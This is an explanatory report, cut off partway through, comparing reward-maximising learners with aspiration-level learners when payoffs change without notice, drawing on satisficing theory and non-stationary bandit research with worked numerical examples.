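# Reference-point and reward-maximising learners when payoffs change without notice

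## What is a hidden change in payoffs, and which learners are compared?

A person, an animal or a computer program learns from payoffs when it chooses repeatedly among the same actions and comes to favour some of them because of their past results. In the simplest case, the learner sees only a single number after each choice, the payoff of the action it took. It does not see what payoffs the other actions would have given, and it is not told the payoff function, the rule that gives each action's payoff. A commuter with two roads to work is in roughly this position, because each morning she finds out only how long her own road took.

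A hidden change in payoffs is one that nobody announces and that shows only in the payoffs the learner receives. If a sign announces a new bridge on the other road, the change is not hidden, and the commuter can try that road the next day. When a hidden change affects only actions the learner no longer takes, the learner can discover it only through exploration, which means trying an action that does not currently look best in order to learn its payoff. Exploration often lowers the learner's payoff, because an action that looks worse often is worse.

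Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013), in *Learning in a Black Box*, studied people in such a setting. Their subjects played a contribution game in groups of four, and in the black-box version each player saw only their own contributions and payoffs. Each round, every player had 40 coins to keep or put into a common pot, and in the low-return games each coin in the pot gave every group member 0.4 coins. If a player's three partners put in 30 coins more than the previous round's partners did, the player receives 12 coins more without having changed anything. The rules are the same, but from the player's point of view the payoff function has shifted, because the payoff from any contribution depends on what strangers contribute. A shop whose sales depend on a rival's prices faces the same kind of hidden change.

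This report compares two of the many kinds of learning rule that researchers have proposed for payoffs that change without notice. A reward-maximising learner scores each action by the rewards it has brought and favours actions with high scores. It has no threshold for a good payoff, so it treats 60 only as more than 40. A reference-point learner judges each payoff against a level that divides good payoffs from bad ones, so the same 60 can be good or bad depending on that level.

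### From the law of effect to satisficing

Both kinds of learner derive from the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). When an animal responds to the same situation repeatedly, responses accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur, while responses followed by discomfort become less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the connection changes.

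Learning then depends on what counts as satisfying. Thorndike defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. He doubted that anyone could predict precisely, without watching, what would satisfy a given animal in a given condition. Later model-builders had to specify this numerically, and they did so in different ways. In the simplest reward-maximising models, the payoff itself strengthens the action, so a payoff of 40 strengthens it, but less than a payoff of 60 does. In reference-point models, the effect depends on whether the payoff lies above or below some level. Shor (2001), in *Learning to Respond*, a working paper that compares learning models with people's choices in a laboratory task, illustrates the difference with a year-end bonus of $1,000, which a new employee may take as a reward but the chief executive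 of the same company will take as a rebuke.

The economist Herbert Simon (1955) reached a similar idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* through a criticism of economic theory. Economists of his day assumed that people know their alternatives clearly and can calculate which is best. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. As one simplification, he proposed a payoff with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the boundary at the aspiration level. An aspiration level is a reference point that the learner wants its payoff to reach.

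Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. This scale treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, though the seller would surely prefer $25,000. Simon had more than one answer to this objection. Offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or reject each before he sees the next and never chooses between the two prices. Or the two-valued payoff may be a fair approximation to a finer scale on which extra money soon adds little.

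The aspiration level can change. Simon suggested, as what he called a "vague principle", that it rises when a person easily finds satisfactory alternatives and falls when they are hard to find. He also described a disappointed chooser who keeps the old standard and considers a wider range of alternatives, and wrote that more persistent organisms rely more on widening the search. This difference matters after a hidden change because a learner that lowers its standard may settle for a poor payoff without trying a better action.

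The 1955 article does not name this way of choosing. In *Satisficing*, a survey of the research that followed, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) date the word "satisficing" to Simon's 1956 sequel, which described an organism of very limited mental powers that could still keep itself alive with a well-adapted rule of this kind. They trace the idea of an aspiration level to Dembo's 1931 work in German psychology. In their summary of the basic procedure, the chooser sets an aspiration level, searches until an alternative meets it, and adjusts the level if none does within a fixed period.

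A man selling his house stops choosing once it is sold, but a learner that must choose every day needs a version of the satisficing rule that it can keep applying. Under this version, the learner keeps an action as long as its payoff reaches the aspiration level, however much better another action might be.

Using a threshold can be a way of maximising. In an appendix, Simon worked out the acceptance price that gives the house seller the highest expected sale price. On any day it equals what he can expect to receive if he refuses today's offers and sets his later acceptance prices optimally. Artinger and colleagues give a second example, the secretary problem, in which an employer sees candidates one at a time in random order and cannot go back. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should pass over roughly the first 37 percent and then take the first who beats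 all of those. Such calculations require a good deal of knowledge about what is still to come; the house seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A hidden change makes that knowledge out of date, and the seller gets no notice of it. In Simon's account, a seller without such knowledge starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts as he goes.

### Memory, reference points and exploration

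A learner's response to a hidden change depends only partly on whether it uses a reference point. Shor separates reference points from two other features: how much of its history a learner keeps and how it experiments.

Memory is the easiest of these to show with numbers. Shor uses a model by the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev in which each action's score is a starting value plus the sum of all the payoffs it has brought, and the chance of choosing an action is its share of the total score. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and two actions have scores of 4 and 1. The learner picks the leading action with probability 0.8, and a single payoff of 1 from the other action cuts that to 0.67. Much later, when the scores are 400 and 100, the probability is again 0.8, but the same payoff cuts it only to 0.798. The learner behaves the same way in both cases before the payoff, but adjusts more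 slowly after more experience. Thorndike's law of exercise also covers this effect. It holds that repetition alone strengthens a response, and he noted that an indifferent response made often may become stronger than a satisfying one made rarely.

Shor puts learners that he calls memoryless at the other extreme. Their next choice probabilities depend only on their present ones, the last action and the last payoff. The past still influences them, though, because the present probabilities reflect everything that happened before in compressed form. An aspiration level that moves with experience is also a kind of memory, since it summarises earlier payoffs in one number.

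A reference point may be a fixed aspiration level, a level that drifts towards recent payoffs, or just the previous round's payoff. Nax and colleagues found evidence that players compare payoffs with the previous round's: they were more likely to keep their contribution after their payoff had risen than after it had fallen. A learner can behave this way without aiming for any particular level. A learner can also combine a reference point with running scores. Shor points out that in some versions of the Roth and Erev model, a reference point is subtracted from each payoff before it enters the score, so a low but positive payoff counts against the action that produced it. That learner keeps a long record and also has a standard for good payoffs, so it doesn't belong wholly to either kind.

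Exploration can be random or directed. A learner that explores at random might take its second-best action with a probability of 5 percent at every choice, whether or not it has reason to suspect a change. Directed exploration depends on what the learner has tried recently. One form favours the actions that have gone untried longest, which is sensible if payoff functions shift, because the learner's knowledge of those actions goes out of date. In another, which Shor calls full sampling, the learner spends a period trying many actions, then returns to the one that looks best until the next such period.

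A reference point can also trigger exploration, which is probably the main reason people confuse the two. A satisficing learner tries other actions when a payoff falls below its aspiration level. Even a learner that keeps running scores will explore if its initial reference point is very high, because every action it tries pays less than that and the untried ones look better. But a learner can compare payoffs with a reference point and still explore only at random, or explore systematically without a reference point.

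A comparison between two named models is hard to interpret because a learner can combine a long or short memory with any reference point, or none, and any way of exploring. Suppose one model sums every payoff since the start, has no reference point and explores at random. The other responds only to the last payoff and searches whenever that payoff falls below an aspiration level. If the second model tracks people better after a hidden change, its whole advantage might come from its shorter memory, so the result wouldn't establish that people have aspirations. A reward-maximising learner that forgot faster might have done as well. Model names make it easier to confuse memory with reference points. Shor's abstract compares "history-dependent" reinforcement models with "satisficing" ones, but the first label describes a memory and the second describes a reference point.

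### Two actions and four hidden changes

A small example shows what a learner can and cannot infer from its own payoffs. The learner chooses between two actions. At first, A always yields 60 and B always yields 40. The learner has tried both and settled on A. Then the payoff function changes once, without notice, in one of four ways.

| Hidden change | A now pays | B now pays | What the learner sees if it keeps choosing A | Best action now | Cost of staying with A, per choice |
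|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A falls, B stays | 30 | 40 | A drop from 60 to 30 | B | 10 |
| 2. Both rise, B by more | 80 | 100 | A rise from 60 to 80 | B | 20 |
| 3. A stays, B rises | 60 | 80 | No difference | B | 20 |
| 4. Both fall by 50 | 10 | −10 | A drop from 60 to 10 | A | 0 |

When only A's payoff falls, the learner's payoff halves and B becomes the better action by 10. This is the easiest case for the learner, because it observes the loss directly and whatever it remembers about B is still true.

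When both actions' payoffs rise, a learner that keeps choosing A sees only its own payoff go up by a third, from 60 to 80. But B now yields 100, so the learner gives up 20 at every choice, twice as much as in the case where A fell. It would see the same rise to 80 if B had stayed at 40.

When only B's payoff rises, the learner sees no change in its own payoffs. It can keep collecting 60 while B yields 80, and it can detect the rise only by trying B again.

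When both payoffs fall by 50, the learner's payoff drops from 60 to 10, the largest drop of the four changes. Its best response is still to choose A, because B now brings a loss of 10 and A is still better by 20. A learner that compares its new payoff of 10 with the 40 it remembers from B has reason to switch, but switching will leave it worse off. Adding the same amount to every payoff, or subtracting it, never changes which action is best, but it can turn every payoff from good to bad for a learner with a fixed reference point.

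The size and direction of the change in A's payoff are therefore a poor guide to whether the learner should switch. It should switch after the drop to 30 but not after the much larger drop to 10, and it cannot determine this if it has not tried B since the change.

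## How does a reward-maximising learner respond to a hidden change?

A reward-maximising learner changes its behaviour after a hidden change only if the new payoffs shift its scores enough. How long that takes depends on how it computes the scores, especially how much weight it still gives to payoffs from before the change.

### Three ways of keeping score

The oldest payoffs weigh most heavily when the learner simply adds payoffs up, as in the model that Roth and Erev proposed in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995):

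new score of the chosen action = old score + payoff

chance of choosing an action = its score ÷ the sum of all scores

The rule was meant to agree with two regularities from psychology, the law of effect and the finding that learning is fast at first and slow later. Learning slows under this rule because the sum of the scores keeps growing.

Shor's example of two actions with scores of 4 and 1 shows how this slows the learner's response to a hidden change. Suppose the favourite, A, now pays 0 and the other action, B, pays 1. A's score stays at 4, because a payoff of 0 adds nothing, and B's score rises by 1 each time the learner picks B. When B's score is b, the learner picks B with probability b/(4 + b), so the next pick of B takes 1 + 4/b periods on average. B's score has to rise from 1 to 4 before the learner is equally likely to pick either action. That takes three picks of B, with average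 waits of 5, 3 and 2.33 periods, or about 10 periods in total.

With scores of 400 and 100 the learner starts from the same odds, but B now has to gain 300 points, and the average wait for its next point at score b is 1 + 400/b periods. Adding up the waits for every b from 100 to 399 gives 300 + 400 × (1/100 + 1/101 + … + 1/399). The sum in brackets is about 1.39, so the total is about 856 periods, 83 times as long as before. This case is favourable because A's payoff falls to zero after the change. If it had merely halved, every choice of A would still raise A's score.

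Roth and Erev tried three modifications of the basic rule. The first sets any probability below 1 percent to zero. An action that drops out this way never comes back, so the learner cannot discover that it has since improved. The second gives part of each payoff to the neighbouring actions, which keeps actions close to a successful one in use. The third adds gradual forgetting by multiplying all scores by a number slightly below 1 after every period. With their value of 0.999, the sum of the scores levels off at about 1,000 times the average payoff. This forgetting is too weak to help in the example, where the sum was only 500 and the learner already needed 856 periods. Multiplying by 0.9 instead would hold the sum to about ten times the average payoff.

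A learner can also score an action by the plain average of the payoffs it has brought. It doesn't have to store them all, because the average after the nth payoff is

new estimate = old estimate + (payoff − old estimate) ÷ n

The step size, the share of the gap by which the estimate moves, is 1/n here. It shrinks with experience, as the effect of a payoff does in Roth and Erev's basic rule. The simplest way to prevent this is to fix the step size at some number α:

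new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

With α = 0.1, the latest payoff makes up 10 percent of the estimate, the one before it 9 percent, and the one before that 8.1 percent. The last seven payoffs make up just over half. If an action's payoff moves to a new level and stays there, the gap between the estimate and that level shrinks by a tenth each time the learner tries the action, however long it has been learning. The same weighting also keeps the estimate fluctuating when payoffs are noisy. Even after 10,000 tries, the estimate is about as unreliable as a plain average of 19 payoffs.

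### The four changes, worked through

Of the two actions in the running example, A has always yielded 60 and B 40. The learner starts with these values as its estimates and uses a step size of 0.1. It always picks the action with the higher estimate and never explores.

When A falls to 30 and B stays at 40, the estimate of A after n more payoffs is 30 + 30 × 0.9ⁿ. It drops below 40 once 0.9ⁿ is less than one third, so the learner switches after 11 periods, having lost 110 relative to choosing B. A learner that takes a plain average over 100 past periods switches only when (6,000 + 30n)/(100 + n) falls below 40. This takes about 200 periods, and the learner loses about 2,000. After 1,000 past periods, it would need about 2,000 more periods to switch.

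When A rises to 80 and B to 100, the learner's estimate of A climbs towards 80 while its estimate of B stays at 40. A's estimated lead over B doubles even though A is now the worse action, so the learner never switches. It also never switches when B alone rises to 80, because none of its estimates change.

When both payoffs fall by 50, the estimate of A is 10 + 50 × 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 40 after 5 periods. The learner then switches to B, although A still pays 20 more. One payoff of −10 from B lowers the estimate of B to 35, so the learner returns to A until the estimate of A soon falls below 35 too. The switching continues until the learner has tried B nine times in 43 periods, which reduces its total payoff by 180. The estimate of B is then below 10, and the learner stays with A because the estimate of A never quite falls to 10.

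In both cases where the learner left A, it left when its estimate of A fell below 40, which was B's payoff the last time the learner tried it. As long as the learner stays away from B, that number works like a reference point. The learner stays at A while A's average payoff is above 40 and leaves if it is lower. If B's past payoff had been 20, the fall of A to 30 would never have made the learner leave, whatever B's payoff is now. So a reward-maximising learner has an implicit reference point, the old estimate of its second-best action. Unlike an aspiration level, this is a belief about one particular action, and the learner corrects it as soon as it tries that action again.

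Exploration makes the learner try B. Suppose the learner tosses a coin between A and B in 5 percent of periods, so that it tries B once every 40 periods on average. After B alone has risen to 80, the learner's estimate of B is 80 − 40 × 0.9ⁿ after n tries. This estimate passes 60 at the seventh try, so the learner takes about 280 periods to switch and misses roughly 5,500 in payoffs. After both payoffs have risen, the learner needs 11 tries of B, or about 440 periods, because its old estimate of B is further from the true payoff. While nothing changes, the same exploration loses 20 every 40 periods, or 0.5 per period. A learner that tossed the coin four times as often would find the improvement in B in about 70 periods, but it would lose 2 per period while nothing changed.

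### Why low regret in a stable world makes a learner slow

Statisticians and computer scientists study how much payoff a learner should give up in order to explore. They call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines and sees only the payout of the one he plays. They measure a learner by its regret, which is the total expected payoff from taking the best action in every period minus the total expected payoff of the actions the learner took. When payoffs change, the best action can differ from period to period, and the strict version of regret compares the learner with someone who always knows the current best action. The figures of 110, 180 and 5,500 above are regrets in this strict sense.

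UCB (upper confidence bound) is a standard reward-maximising rule for stable payoffs. It picks the action with the highest sum of average payoff so far and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is proportional to √(log t ÷ n), where t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried the action. It shrinks as the learner tries the action and grows slowly while the learner neglects it. If payoffs never change, the number of times UCB tries each inferior action in T periods grows roughly in proportion to log T. Its regret grows at the same rate, which is the slowest any reasonable rule can achieve.

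Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that this efficiency has a price. Within limits on how often the learner tries the inferior action, its regret in some world with a hidden change is at least

constant × T ÷ (its regret in the stable world)

To see the idea behind the proof, suppose a learner would try the worst action 10 times in 10,000 periods if nothing changed. If the periods are divided into 10 stretches of 1,000, each stretch contains one try on average. Now suppose the worst action becomes the best during one stretch, picked at random. When payoffs are noisy, one try is not enough to reveal the improvement, so the learner probably carries on as before and misses the higher payoff for most of the 1,000 periods. A learner that would have made 100 tries leaves gaps of only about 100 periods between them.

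UCB tries the inferior action only about log T times, so its regret under a hidden change is at least of order T/log T, which is hardly better than not learning at all. The regret from trying the inferior action in the stable world balances the regret from missing a change when the learner tries that action about √T times. So no learner can keep its regret below order √T in both the stable world and the world with a hidden change.

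Garivier and Moulines also simulated three actions that succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 over 10,000 periods, except that the third succeeds with probability 0.9 between periods 3,000 and 5,000. UCB detected the improvement quickly, because it had tried the third action so rarely that the bonus was still large. But after period 5,000 it took a very long time to return to the first action. It had recorded about 2,000 payoffs from the third action's good spell, and on the averages alone it would have needed about 8,000 more periods to bring that action's average below 0.5, when only 5,000 were left.

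### Forgetting on purpose

One remedy is to give older payoffs less weight. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed, multiplies the weight of every past payoff by a number just below 1 in each period. Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, uses only the most recent payoffs, such as those from the last 400 periods.

With a constant step size, an old payoff loses weight only when the learner tries the same action again, so the estimate of 40 for B could stay in place forever. In discounted and sliding-window UCB, old payoffs lose weight over time whether or not the learner tries the action. As the tries of B fade from the record, the exploration bonus for B grows until the learner tries B again.

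Garivier and Moulines showed that with C abrupt changes in T periods, the regret of sliding-window UCB grows no faster than √(C × T × log T), and that discounted UCB does slightly worse. No learner can guarantee slower growth than √T, so apart from the logarithm, this is the best possible growth in T. The guarantee requires choosing the window based on the number of changes. With payoffs between 0 and 1, 10,000 periods and two changes, their formula gives a window of about 430 periods. But a learner that cannot observe changes will rarely know how many to expect. If changes keep coming at a steady rate, the regret bound grows in proportion to T, since the learner falls behind again after each one.

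In their simulations, both rules lost much less time after the changes than plain UCB. They also followed a payoff that rose and fell smoothly, which plain UCB failed to do. Sliding windows are used in larger systems too. For example, the Atari-playing agent in *Agent57* (2020) uses a simplified sliding-window UCB with some random choices added, on the grounds that plain UCB cannot adapt when payoffs change.

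Payoffs can drift a little in every period, so counting changes is a crude way to measure how unstable they are. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) measure total variation instead. They take the largest movement in any action's expected payoff in each period, add these movements up over all T periods, and assume that the sum stays within a budget V. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rise in B's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.4 to the sum, whether it is sudden or slow.

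They showed that with K actions, the lowest regret any learner can guarantee is of order (K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The hardest case for the learner is a long series of small changes. The T periods are divided into batches of length L, and in each batch one action, drawn at random, is better than the others by about 1/√L. That advantage is too small to find reliably within L noisy periods, so the learner loses about √L per batch and T/√L overall. Shorter batches would increase the total loss, but they require more and larger changes, which the budget limits. For a fixed budget, the shortest possible batches are about T^(2/3) periods long, so the regret is also of order T^(2/3).

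Their own learner nearly achieves this by running a standard rule called Exp3 and erasing everything it has learned at fixed intervals. Exp3 favours actions with high past payoffs but always keeps some random choice. For two actions, 5,000 periods and a budget of 3, the formula gives a restart about every 157 periods. In simulations with a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as T to the power 0.70, close to the predicted 0.67. The match was looser when the budget grew as the square root of T, with a power of 0.92 against a predicted 0.83.

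These rates differ widely over long horizons. When T is one million periods, ignoring constants, log T is about 14, √T is 1,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T/log T is about 72,000.

### Testing for a change and starting again

If payoffs stay the same for long stretches, a learner that constantly forgets keeps discarding information that is still good. It can instead remember everything, run a statistical test for a change, and start afresh when the test indicates one.

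*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) uses a common type of test. The test splits the payoffs since the last restart at every possible point and compares the average payoffs before and after each split. It gives the difference more weight when both sides contain many payoffs and less when payoffs are noisy. If the largest weighted difference exceeds a slowly rising threshold, the learner restarts.

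Suppose A's payoffs have averaged 60 over 100 periods, with a standard deviation of 20, and the average then falls to 30. With a false-alarm setting of 5 percent, this test needs about 21 further payoffs to detect the change, if the observed averages match their expected values. If the average falls by only 10, the test will typically never detect the change, because 100 noisy earlier payoffs give too imprecise an estimate of the old average. Gafni and colleagues consider that acceptable. They call detecting every change "neither necessary nor desirable", since missing small or brief changes does little harm.

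Missing a larger change can make a later one harder to detect. If the learner overlooks the fall from 60 to 30, it keeps averaging payoffs from before and after the change, and the result may be about 45. A later move to 45 would then match that average. Gafni and colleagues designed their threshold to limit this problem and proved that their rule comes close to the best possible performance. However, their learner tracks only a single average, which it observes in every period, so it does not need to explore.

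Payoffs in the running example have no noise, so a learner can treat any payoff that differs from the action's last one as a sign of change. It can then discard both estimates, try each action once and keep the better one. The table compares this learner with the earlier one. The last two columns both include the 5 percent of choices made at random.

| Hidden change | Higher estimate, no exploration | Higher estimate, random choices | Alarm and restart, random choices |
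|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A falls, B stays | Switches after 11 periods | About the same | Switches within 3 periods |
| 2. Both rise, B by more | Never switches | About 440 periods | Switches within 3 periods |
| 3. A stays, B rises | Never switches | About 280 periods | About 40 periods |
| 4. Both fall by 50 | Tries B nine times, at a cost of 180 | About the same | Tries B once, at a cost of 20 |

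The alarm helps most when both payoffs rise. The other learner has no reason to leave A when A's payoff rises, but the alarm responds to a rise as strongly as to a fall, because either is evidence that the old estimate of B may be out of date. In a sense the alarm also uses a reference point, since it compares each payoff with the action's own past payoffs, but it detects whether a payoff is unusual rather than whether it is good.

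An alarm cannot detect a change in an action that the learner never tries. In *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) show that a good test needs on the order of log T payoffs from an action to detect a change in it, but UCB, an efficient learner, takes about all T periods to try an inferior action that often. They therefore force the learner to try every action at regular intervals, and more often after each alarm. If the changes are far enough apart, this reduces regret to order √(K × C × T × log T), close to the best possible, for many combinations of test and learning rule.

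The simulations used five actions, 100,000 periods and payoffs between 0 and 1. With about 10 changes per run, plain UCB had an average regret of 7,563, while the best combination of a learner and a test for change had 972. When payoffs changed about every 32 periods, the tests caught at most 6 percent of the changes, but the best combination still had a regret of 12,808, against 17,044 for UCB. The simulations also support the trade-off that Garivier and Moulines proved. klUCB, a refined version of UCB, does better than UCB when payoffs are stable because it tries inferior actions less often, but without a test for change it did worse than UCB at every simulated rate of change.

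Their evidence for forced exploration is weaker. In 20 runs of 10 million periods, average regret was 20,729 with it and 22,260 without it, a difference well within the spread between runs. At their settings, only about one in 35,000 periods was a forced round at the start of a run, so the comparison was unlikely to show a large effect. Restarts also make the learner try every action again, which may be why it performed so well without forced rounds.

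A method with a good guarantee can still perform poorly over realistic horizons. MASTER, a method by Wei and Luo, detects changes without knowing their number and achieves the best possible growth rate of regret. But in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) proved that MASTER's tests cannot raise an alarm in fewer than 1.24 billion periods, or 39 years at one choice per second. With the settings Wei and Luo proposed, even a problem with two actions needs at least 143 billion periods. In the simulations by Huang and colleagues with about 10 changes, MASTER had a regret of 13,289, considerably worse than UCB without any test for changes.

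Work from 2026 looks for ways to reduce the payoff lost to exploration. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) proposes forced exploration that is frequent after a restart and then becomes rarer, so the learner need not know the number of changes in advance. Another approach is to look for settings in which changes show up in the payoffs of the action the learner already takes. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) does this for a problem in automatic control, where the controller monitors its normal output for changes. The paper also cites a result by Mukherjee and Maillard that regret can stay logarithmic in bandit problems if all actions change at the same moment, because the learner can then detect the change from the payoffs of its current action.

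## How does a learner with an aspiration level respond?

A learner with an aspiration level can react to a hidden change after a single payoff, because it only checks whether the latest payoff was good enough. It doesn't have to wait for its estimate of one action to fall below its estimate of another. It therefore responds quickly when the payoff from its current action falls, but it has no reason to search when a better payoff becomes available from another action.

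### Compare, respond, adjust

In each period the learner takes an action and compares the payoff with its aspiration level. If the payoff reaches that level, the learner repeats the action. If it falls short, the learner moves away from the action, either at once or with some probability. Then it adjusts the aspiration level:

new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how persistent the aspiration is. At λ = 1 the aspiration never changes. At λ = 0.9 a payoff of 30 lowers an aspiration of 60 to 57. At λ = 0 the aspiration equals the previous payoff, so the learner compares each payoff with the one before, as Nax and colleagues found in their contribution games.

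The formula has the same form as an estimate with a constant step size of 1 − λ. But a reward-maximising learner keeps a separate estimate for each action, while a learner with an aspiration level keeps a single aspiration, which it updates after every payoff from any action. A learner that switches from action A to action B therefore judges B against an aspiration it formed while choosing A.

Models differ in how strongly the learner responds. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) modelled two players who repeatedly play a game with two actions each. A player always repeats its action if the payoff reaches its aspiration level. Otherwise, it switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall. This is strict satisficing, since a player with an aspiration of 60 repeats its action whether it receives 80 or 100.

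In other models, a larger surplus reinforces the action more. Shor attributes this version to the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin and points out that such a learner does not satisfice, because it keeps responding to higher payoffs. Suppose the learner picks A with probability 0.5, and each point of surplus closes 1 percent of the gap between that probability and 1. With an aspiration of 60, a payoff of 80 raises the probability to 0.6 and a payoff of 100 raises it to 0.7. A satisficing learner would repeat A with certainty after either payoff.

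The simplest aspiration rule is win-stay, lose-shift, in which the learner repeats an action after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. Tanabe and Masuda (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, derive it from a more general rule by fixing the aspiration and making the response all-or-nothing. Their players face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player with an aspiration between 2 and 4 stays after a payoff of 4 or 5 and shifts after 0 or 2. If the aspiration is below 0, the player never changes its action except by mistake, and if it is above 5, the player changes in every round. A hidden change that moves all the payoffs from one side of the aspiration to the other can therefore turn constant repetition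 into constant switching, or the reverse.

### The four changes from an aspiration of 60

In the running example, the learner has settled on A with an aspiration of 60. The table shows three versions of this learner, each of which switches whenever a payoff falls below its aspiration. Losses are relative to the payoff from the best action after the change.

| Hidden change | Aspiration fixed at 60 | Aspiration keeps 90% of its old value | Aspiration equals the last payoff |
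|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A falls, B stays | Alternates forever, losing 5 per period | Settles on B in period 16, after losing 80 | Settles on B in period 2, after losing 10 |
| 2. Both rise, B by more | Stays with A, losing 20 per period | Stays with A, losing 20 per period | Stays with A, losing 20 per period |
| 3. A stays, B rises | Stays with A, losing 20 per period | Stays with A, losing 20 per period | Stays with A, losing 20 per period |
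| 4. Both fall by 50 | Alternates forever, losing 10 per period | Returns to A for good in period 19, after losing 180 | Returns to A for good in period 3, after losing 20 |

When A falls to 30, all three versions leave it after one payoff. With a fixed aspiration, the learner then searches forever, because B's 40 also falls short and no action yields 60 any more. After both payoffs have fallen by 50, the same endless search loses the learner twice as much per period, and it would have done better not to react at all.

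A learner whose aspiration moves eventually stops searching. If it kept choosing A, its aspiration would fall just as the reward-maximising learner's estimate of A did, dropping below 40 after 11 periods, and B would then satisfy it. A learner that alternates in the meantime takes a little longer, because the payoffs of 40 from B slow the fall of its aspiration. But it spends about half of those periods on B, so it loses 80, compared with 110 for the reward-maximising learner. When both payoffs fall, each learner tries B nine times and loses 180, though the aspiration learner takes 18 periods to do so and the reward-maximising learner takes 43.

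The learner finds the better action here without comparing A with B, because its aspiration falls from above and reaches the higher payoff first. This requires it to try both actions while its aspiration is still high. Suppose instead that it switches with a probability of 1 percent for each point of shortfall. After A's payoff falls to 30, it switches with a probability of 30 percent in the first period, 27 percent in the second, and so on as its aspiration sinks towards 30. The chance that it never tries B is about 4 percent. If its aspiration moves halfway to 30 in each period, that chance is 51 percent. A learner that lowers its aspiration quickly therefore often stays with A at the reduced payoff.

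The learner that compares each payoff with the last one does best in the table, but only because the payoffs have no noise. If they varied randomly, each payoff would be as likely to be lower than the last as higher, and this learner would keep leaving a good action for no reason.

None of the three versions responds when B's payoff rises above A's. Even when A rises to 80 as well, a moving aspiration climbs towards 80 from below, so A's payoff never falls short of it. These learners respond quickly to losses but not to missed gains. A temporary gain can also lead them to treat a previously satisfactory payoff as a loss. Once the aspiration has climbed to nearly 80, a return of A to 60 sets off a search, although 60 was enough before.

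A learner that responds to the size of the surplus is more likely to discover that B has improved, provided it has not ruled out B completely. If it still picks B 2 percent of the time when B's payoff rises to 80, it tries B after about 50 periods on average. That single payoff, 20 points above its aspiration, raises the probability of B to about 22 percent. If it had reduced the probability of B to zero, it would miss the change just as the other learners do.

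### Trembles and mistakes

A satisfied learner can find a missed gain if its aspiration occasionally jumps. Karandikar and colleagues included such jumps, or trembles, in their model. When the aspiration jumps above the current payoff, the learner becomes dissatisfied and searches until its aspiration falls again. If only B's payoff has risen, to 80, and the aspiration jumps from 60 to 70, the learner is no longer satisfied with A, tries B, and is satisfied at once. The reward-maximising learner in the same position needed seven tries of B before its estimate rose far enough.

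The delay then depends on how often a jump is high enough. Suppose the aspiration has a 1 percent chance in each period of jumping to a random level between 0 and 100. While A pays 60, 40 percent of jumps land above that, so one does about every 250 periods. After both payoffs have risen, A pays 80 and only 20 percent of jumps exceed it, so the wait is about 500 periods. The reward-maximising learner, choosing at random in 5 percent of periods, took about 280 periods in the first case and 440 in the second.

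The loss in payoff is similar too. While A yields 60 and B yields 40, an upward jump in aspiration makes the learner try B about five times on average before its aspiration sinks below 60 again. It loses about 100 each time, or 0.4 per period, compared with 0.5 for the random choices. So trembles let the learner discover gains it would otherwise miss, and they reduce its payoff by about as much as exploration reduces a reward-maximising learner's.

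Small random jumps in the aspiration level, called trembles, are much less useful than large ones. Karandikar and colleagues mainly considered trembles that stay close to the current aspiration. Shor notes that when payoffs have no noise, such trembles would rarely cause disappointment, so a learner would almost certainly settle on an action from its first few periods and repeat it for the rest of his 600-period task. He therefore let the aspiration jump anywhere within the range of possible payoffs.

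A mistaken action can also start a search, as Tanabe and Masuda show for two players stuck in mutual defection. Both aspirations are close to 2, the payoff each player gets, although each would get 4 if both cooperated. Suppose each new aspiration is 90 percent the old one and 10 percent the latest payoff, and one player cooperates by mistake. The other player receives 5, which raises its aspiration to 2.3. In the next round both defect, and the second player's payoff of 2 is now below its aspiration. It therefore tries cooperation in the round after that, and the first player receives 5. After one more round of mutual defection, 2 is below both aspirations, so both players switch to cooperation and cooperate from then on.

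This escape works only if aspirations change slowly. The second player gets 0 when it tries cooperation, and if its aspiration follows payoffs too closely, that 0 lowers the aspiration back below 2. With these payoffs, Tanabe and Masuda's condition requires the aspiration to keep more than about 82 percent of its old value in each round.

### Noise and probability matching

When payoffs are noisy, a learner that judges each payoff separately can't distinguish bad luck from a hidden change. Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning With Endogenous Aspirations*, showed that a moving aspiration can both help and harm a single learner in the long run when payoffs are noisy. It can help because a fixed aspiration may be so high that even the best action disappoints, as an aspiration of 60 was after A's payoff fell. A moving aspiration falls to an attainable level.

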